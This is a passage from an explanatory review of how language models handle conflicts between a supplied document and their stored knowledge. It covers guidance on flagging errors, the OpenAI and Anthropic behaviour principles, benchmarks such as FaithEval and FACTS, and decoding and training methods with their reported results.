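An assistant can often avoid choosing by attributing the claim to the document and adding its doubts: "The leaflet gives a maximum of 8 grams a day. The usual limit is 4, so check with a pharmacist before relying on it." The user then has both figures and knows which one came from the leaflet. The annotators in the *MemToC* study generally preferred responses that pointed out a disagreement.

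One drawback of this approach is needless warnings. If an assistant comments on every unusual figure in a long report, the reader will start skipping the comments, including the one about the dose. Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2024), in *FaithEval*, found a related problem when they told two models to answer "conflict" if a passage contained conflicting information. On ordinary passages with no conflict, the instruction lowered average accuracy from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. A note beside the answer would probably do less damage, since the reader would still get the answer.

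The other risk is that the assistant corrects a document that was right. In the first row of the table above, an assistant that sided with its memory in every disagreement would be wrong 31% of the time. A reader who trusts the assistant might then reject an accurate document. The risk is greatest with recent news, which Zhang and Stadie found models too quick to call fake.

Careful wording reduces the harm. "This differs from the limit I know of, which may have changed" invites the user to check, while "The leaflet is wrong" discourages it. An assistant can also be selective about when it gives a warning. Warnings are most justified when a document misstates a well-known, stable fact in a way that could hurt someone, and least justified for private or recent details that the model has no way of knowing.

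### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish principles for how their models should behave. The principles below are general, so applying them to the leaflet takes some inference.

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes OpenAI's Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec sets out a chain of command in which OpenAI's own instructions come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the Spec's guidelines.

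In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) suggests limiting the effects of a model's mistakes by trying to avoid factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier version, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists avoiding factual errors as a user-level rule and expressing uncertainty as a guideline.

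Under this approach, an assistant would normally mention the leaflet's mistake because the user needs to know about it. A user who wanted only the translation could ask for no comments, and a developer could do the same for a tool that fills in spreadsheets. The main exception is instructions in certain harmful categories, which the assistant should refuse or answer more safely.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) puts more weight on judgement. In most cases, Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out any suitable rules itself, and to find the best action where rules would fail. Anthropic may also add guidance on particular matters. Its examples include medical advice and tool integrations, both of which could involve faulty documents.

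An assistant that followed this approach would consider what the person needs the leaflet for and how much harm the wrong dose could do. This suits the five requests, since each calls for a different response. But a developer who processes thousands of leaflets can't easily predict when the model will add a comment. A chain of command makes this more predictable, but an instruction to translate without comment could suppress an important warning.

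### What benchmarks reward

Whatever principles they publish, developers also want their models to score well on public tests, and some of these tests reward only faithfulness to the document or only correctness about the world.

FaithEval has three tasks. The passage lacks the answer in the first, contains conflicting answers in the second, and supports a wrong answer in the third, called the counterfactual task. For the roughly 1,000 items in the counterfactual task, Ming and colleagues took school science questions and had a language model write several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong answer, for example that wood is magnetic. A model scores a point by giving that wrong answer. GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the questions correctly without a passage, but with one it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. On a sample of the questions, people gave the passage's answer 95%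 of the time.

Ming and colleagues are right to describe this as a gap in faithfulness, because the prompt tells the model to use "only the information provided in the context". The question is therefore equivalent to one asked "according to this leaflet", and the model should give the passage's answer. Someone who values correctness might still be pleased that GPT-4o so often rejected the passage's false answer. A high score suggests that a model follows such instructions, not that it would handle a false passage well without them. *Thomson* uses only FaithEval's other two tasks.

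Google's FACTS benchmarks treat the two standards as separate skills. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how well long responses stick to a supplied document. Each of its 1,719 prompts includes an instruction to use only the document, even where outside knowledge conflicts with it. Other language models grade each response and fail it if it doesn't properly address the request or if even one informative claim lacks support in the prompt.

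*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) added three more tests. One has 2,104 factual questions that models answer from memory, and the other two cover web search and images. The table shows its 2025 results for some of the models.

| Model | Sticking to a document | Answering from memory | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 68.8% |
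| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% | 51.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 51.5% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% | 50.4% |

GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash have almost the same average score, but Gemini is much better with documents and GPT-4.1 is much better from memory. From Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, the memory score rose by 13 points while the document score fell by 5. This fits the trade-off Bi and colleagues describe, but the two models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish it.

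Separate scores still don't show what a model does when its memory and a document disagree. The memory test supplies no document, and the document test's instructions specify which source to use. Neither FaithEval nor FACTS gives credit for reporting a document's claim and flagging it as false. FaithEval accepts any response that mentions the expected answer, so adding a warning wouldn't change the score. In the FACTS document test, a summary of the leaflet could fail for adding that the usual limit is 4 grams, because the leaflet doesn't support that claim.

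A test that rewarded such a response would need to check whether the response gives the leaflet's figure accurately, whether it gives the true figure, and whether a reader can tell which is which. Like any test of this kind, it would need both correct and faulty leaflets.

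## Which methods help a model choose between document and memory?

Developers can try to control whether a model relies on the document or its memory by changing the prompt or, as JuICE and ParamMute do, by altering activity inside the network. Most other methods either change how the model picks each word or train it further. Some of these methods aim to make the model follow the document more often, whether or not the document is true, while others aim to select whichever source is right.

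### Making the model follow the document

At each step, a model gives every possible next word a score, and *decoding* is the procedure that picks a word from those scores. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*, which needs no training. The software runs the model twice, once with the document and once with only the question, and combines the scores:

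New score = (1 + a) × score with document − a × score without document

The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding. Suppose the Néma passage leaves Paris with a score of 3 and Néma with 2, while without the passage they score 4 and 0. With a = 0.5:

Paris: 1.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 2.5

Néma: 1.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 3

Ordinary decoding would pick Paris, but the new rule picks Néma. The passage lowered the score for Paris and raised the score for Néma, and the rule amplifies both changes. With these scores, the false answer wins whenever a is above one third. The formula does not depend on whether the passage is true, so it would help a genuine correction in the same way.

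Shi and colleagues tested the method on NQ-Swap, the Natural Questions passages with swapped names from the 2021 study. With a = 1, LLaMA-30B gave the swapped-in name 37.7% of the time, up from 9.6%. Accuracy also rose, from 25.8% to 50.6%, on instructions that go against habit, such as ending "Better late than" with "early". On the original passages, LLaMA-30B improved from 23.8% to 34.0%, but the larger of two instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 models fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

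Later tests found a much larger loss of accuracy on ordinary passages. In *Enhancing Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models through Contrastive Decoding*, Zhao, Monti and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2 70B trivia questions with the passages supplied by the dataset. Its accuracy was 79.7% with no passage, 76.1% with passages and ordinary decoding, and 31.4% with passages and context-aware decoding. The models in the 2023 study may have avoided such a large drop because most of them used even correct passages poorly, which left more room for improvement.

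Another invented example shows how this loss can happen. Suppose a passage agrees with the model, so Paris scores 6 with or without it, but the passage also raises the score of "royal" from 2 to 5. With a = 1, Paris still scores 6, while "royal" now scores 8. The right answer gains little because the model already expected it, so an irrelevant word from the passage can overtake it. In one real case, Llama3-70B was asked how many steps the CN Tower has, and with context-aware decoding it described people who had climbed them.

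In *AdaCAD*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this by setting *a* separately for each word. They set it to the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the document. This is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two sets of probabilities from their midpoint, and it runs from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). In the first example, the passage did not change the model's probabilities very much, so *a* would be only about 0.11 if Paris and Néma were the only possible words. Paris would then beat Néma by 2.9 to 2.2.

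To compare conflict with agreement, Wang and colleagues built a second set of passages that contained Llama3-70B's own answers. The table shows the model's accuracy.

| Decoding | Passage contradicts memory | Passage agrees with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.6% | 88.2% |
| Context-aware | 79.6% | 64.0% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% |

AdaCAD avoids most of the loss but keeps less than half of the gain. Across six question sets, it raised Llama3-70B's average accuracy by 2.2 percentage points over ordinary decoding. All of that increase came from a 14.3-point rise on NQ-Swap, and the average over the other five sets fell slightly.

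Zhao, Monti and colleagues instead start from the scores without a document and add the difference between the scores with a relevant passage and those with an irrelevant one. In their tests, this raised Llama-2 70B's accuracy on the trivia questions from 76.1% to 81.7%. But when Wang and colleagues tried the method on Llama3-70B, accuracy on trivia questions from the same source fell from 90.2% to 81.0%.

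A more recent method applies context-aware decoding only when a small classifier predicts a conflict. In *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the classifier to make this prediction from the model's attention to the document and to its own output. If it predicts no conflict, the model decodes as usual. In the main tests, the context-aware decoding parameter *a* was between 0.5 and 1.

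Changing the decoding only when a classifier flagged a conflict raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on 4,466 questions with passages written by a language model. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 73.8% when the passage conflicted with the stored fact, and from 77.5% to 85.0% when it did not. The second gain is puzzling because it would have to come from passages that the classifier wrongly flagged as conflicts, since the decoding was unchanged for the rest. The classifier needs labelled examples, and training it on one dataset and testing it on another lowered results by 1.3 to 4.3 points. Each answer took about twice as long as with plain context-aware decoding.

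*No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to avoid making answers worse when the document should make no difference. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (November 2026) proposes another contrastive method for following the context. All methods of this type need the model's word scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Rewarding the document's answer

Training can push a model much harder towards the document. In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had models answer questions about passages with swapped names. They rewarded responses that contained the swapped-in name and not the original answer, and penalised responses that contained the original answer or neither. Another penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

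The test used altered passages and questions the models had answered correctly unaided. After reinforcement learning, Llama-2-7b-chat gave the swapped-in name 94.9% of the time, up from 46.0%, and its memorization ratio fell from 40.0% to 0.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its use of the swapped-in name to 92.4%. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 21.7% to 17.1% after reinforcement learning and to 14.1% after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning raised its score on a broad knowledge test by 3 points.

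The training carried over unevenly to coherent passages. On the StrategyQA passages from Xie and colleagues' study, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 77.1% for Vicuna-7B but fell from 73.5% to 64.9% for Llama-2-7b-chat. Zhang and colleagues trained on both original and altered passages but tested only on conflicts, so it is unknown whether the training lowers accuracy when documents agree with the model.

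### Trying to pick the right source

Wu and colleagues found that models follow documents less often when they are confident in their own answers, and proposed a simple correction based on this. The model answers once with the document and once without, and the software keeps the answer whose words had the higher average probability. Answers given with a document nearly always have high probabilities, which biases the comparison in their favor. A calibrated version therefore ranks each answer's probability among those of other answers produced the same way, with or without a document, and compares the ranks.

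The table shows the effect of the calibrated version on the ClashEval questions. As explained earlier, Wu and colleagues' published rates appear to be half the true ones, so the table doubles them.

| Model | False answers adopted, before | False answers adopted, after | Wrong answers kept despite a true document, before | Wrong answers kept despite a true document, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61% | 21% | 4% | 17% |
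| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 22% | 6% | 29% |
| Llama-3 8B | 53% | 22% | 4% | 38% |

GPT-4o's accuracy on these conflicts rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. Randomly swapping in closed-book answers until the same share of corrections was rejected would have given 57.5%, so the probabilities carry useful information.

But whether the correction reduces total errors depends on how often the document is wrong. For GPT-4o, it prevented about 39 errors per 100 false documents and caused about 13 per 100 true ones. If we ignore replies that match neither source, it reduces total errors only when more than about a quarter of the conflicting documents are false. A company whose manuals are nearly always right would get more errors by using it.

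Huang and colleagues, who proposed the standard of situated faithfulness, compared rules of this kind with asking the model to reason. In one reasoning method, the model answers once from memory and once from the document, then writes out how confident it is in each answer and chooses between them. Reasoning methods worked better than rules for GPT-4o, which gained up to 24.2 points over an ordinary prompt, while rules worked better for Llama-3-8B.

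They also trained Llama-3-8B to reason about such conflicts. For each training question, they told the model which source was right and asked it to explain why. Then they told it the opposite and collected a second explanation. They used direct preference optimization to train the model to prefer the first explanation. In tests that paired every question with both a correct and an incorrect text, the model improved by an average of 8.9%, including on datasets it had not trained on.

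Li and colleagues, whose experiment compared claims from users and documents, fine-tuned two models on all 13 versions of their questions. After fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B kept 67% of its correct answers when given a wrong claim, up from 18%, but corrected 65% of its wrong answers when given a correct claim, down from 92%. Llama3-8B kept 59% of its correct answers, up from 25%, and corrected 65% of its wrong ones, down from 86%.

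The paper describes the models as still very willing to accept corrections, which understates a drop of 27 points. But Qwen also became better at telling right claims from wrong ones. If a model accepted both equally often, the percentage of right claims it accepted and the percentage of wrong claims it rejected would add up to about 100. For Qwen, this total rose from 110 to 132. Part of the improvement came from learning the tasks themselves, since fine-tuning on the same questions with no claims raised the total to 119.

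After the training, Qwen's overall accuracy fell from 96.7% to 89.6% when a claim agreed with the right answer or corrected a wrong one, and rose from 66.1% to 74.6% when there was no claim. Scores on two general tests changed by no more than about 2 points in either model. The claims were short statements, so the training may not prepare a model for a long, detailed false document.

*Knowledgeable-R1*, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers from either source. It works in three steps:

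1. The model answers each training question several times with only the question, and several times with a retrieved passage as well.
2. The software takes the answers from memory and calculates how likely the model would be to give them with the passage present.
3. Training makes those answers more likely if they scored better than the answers based on the passage, and less likely if they scored worse.

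Retrieved passages are usually helpful, so answers from memory would lose most of these comparisons, and the model might stop answering from memory. The method therefore reduces the penalty for a losing answer from memory, in some cases to a hundredth of its normal size.

On one set of false passages, the method reached 37.3% accuracy, compared with 8.1% for an ordinary prompt and 19.7% for standard reinforcement learning with passages. The paper reports no loss when all the retrieved text is accurate. The original model scored 25.8% with an ordinary prompt and no passage, which is lower than the trained model's score with false passages. A false passage is unlikely to supply the right answer, so part of the gain probably comes from the model getting better at the questions in general.

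### When a better score means more errors

Reinforcement learning produced opposite behavior in these two studies because the rewards were opposite. Zhang and colleagues call a model trustworthy if it answers from the context and not from memory. But on their test, the model knew the right answer and the passage gave a randomly chosen wrong one, so the rise from 46.0% to 94.9% means the model adopted about twice as many false answers.

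The same problem affects the decoding methods. Shi and colleagues motivate their work with real news, such as Argentina's third World Cup win, after which LLaMA still answered "Two". But they report some of their largest gains on NQ-Swap, a dataset built from random substitutions. Zhou, Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade answers and instructed it to judge by the document and ignore outside information, so an answer that corrected a false passage would normally fail.

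The table shows what each method's tests could detect.

| Method | Credit for rejecting a false document | Test with true documents |
|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | No | Yes, but not separately for wrong memories |
| AdaCAD | No | Yes, but not separately for wrong memories |
| Zhou, Li and colleagues' decoding | No | Yes, but not separately for wrong memories |
| Zhang and colleagues' training | No | No separate test |
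| Token-probability correction | Yes | Yes, where memory was wrong |
| Huang and colleagues' training | Yes | Yes, with right and wrong memories combined |
| Li and colleagues' fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, where memory was wrong |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | Yes | Yes, with overall accuracy |

Only the token-probability correction and Li and colleagues' fine-tuning have separate figures for how often the model abandons a right answer because of a false document and how often it keeps a wrong answer despite a true one. Both methods made the first mistake less common but the second more common.

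False passages are useful for testing because if a model repeats a random name from the passage, its answer must have come from there. This makes NQ-Swap a fair test for a tool that reports the contents of contracts or summarizes articles, where faithfulness is the goal. It is a poor guide to whether a search assistant will give more correct answers.

We also can't assume that the gains would carry over to genuine corrections. Kortukov and colleagues found that models rarely kept an old mistake when a real document corrected it, so a method that weakens the influence of memory would have few such mistakes to fix. Newer models also accept most single false sentences without such a method. For them, making the document more influential is likely to prevent few errors and may add some.

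The reward that Zhang and colleagues use also discourages a useful kind of answer. They noticed that GPT-4 tended to give both the passage's claim and the answer from its memory. The reward penalizes any response containing the original answer, so a model that wrote "The passage names Néma, but the capital was Paris" would receive the same penalty as one that ignored the passage. Training with this reward could remove the warnings that would help a user most.

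### What more information could add

Methods that try to pick the right source rely mainly on the model's existing knowledge and the supplied text. This seriously limits them when a fact has changed, because comparing a model's confidence in two answers won't show that an election has taken place.

Dates can help a model choose between document and memory. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, large models reliably rejected old advice when the prompt gave its expiry date, but not when they had to work out the date themselves. Information about a source's reliability could also help, but Qwen3-32B ignored it in Ravikiran and Vohra's tests.

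A second search could add new evidence. In the earlier example of a familiar fact and an ordinary document, memory was right in 69% of disagreements. Suppose the question is yes-or-no and a search finds another document, also right 80% of the time, whose errors are independent of both:

| Result of the second search | Probability that memory is right |
|---|---|
| New document agrees with memory | 0.18 × 0.8 / (0.18 × 0.8 + 0.08 × 0.2) = 90% |
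| New document agrees with the first document | 0.18 × 0.2 / (0.18 × 0.2 + 0.08 × 0.8) = 36% |

The second result reverses the best choice, and more reflection on the original two sources could not have justified the reversal. A page that only copied the first result would not have changed the choice.

The closest experimental evidence, from Wu and colleagues, is mixed. The four extra documents made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to adopt a false answer, but they also lowered accuracy when the main document was correct, from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus. On drug doses, Claude Opus's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 71.9%. The software chose the extra documents for their similarity to the question, so many may not have addressed the disputed figure. Wu and colleagues did not test a search aimed at that figure, which might do better.
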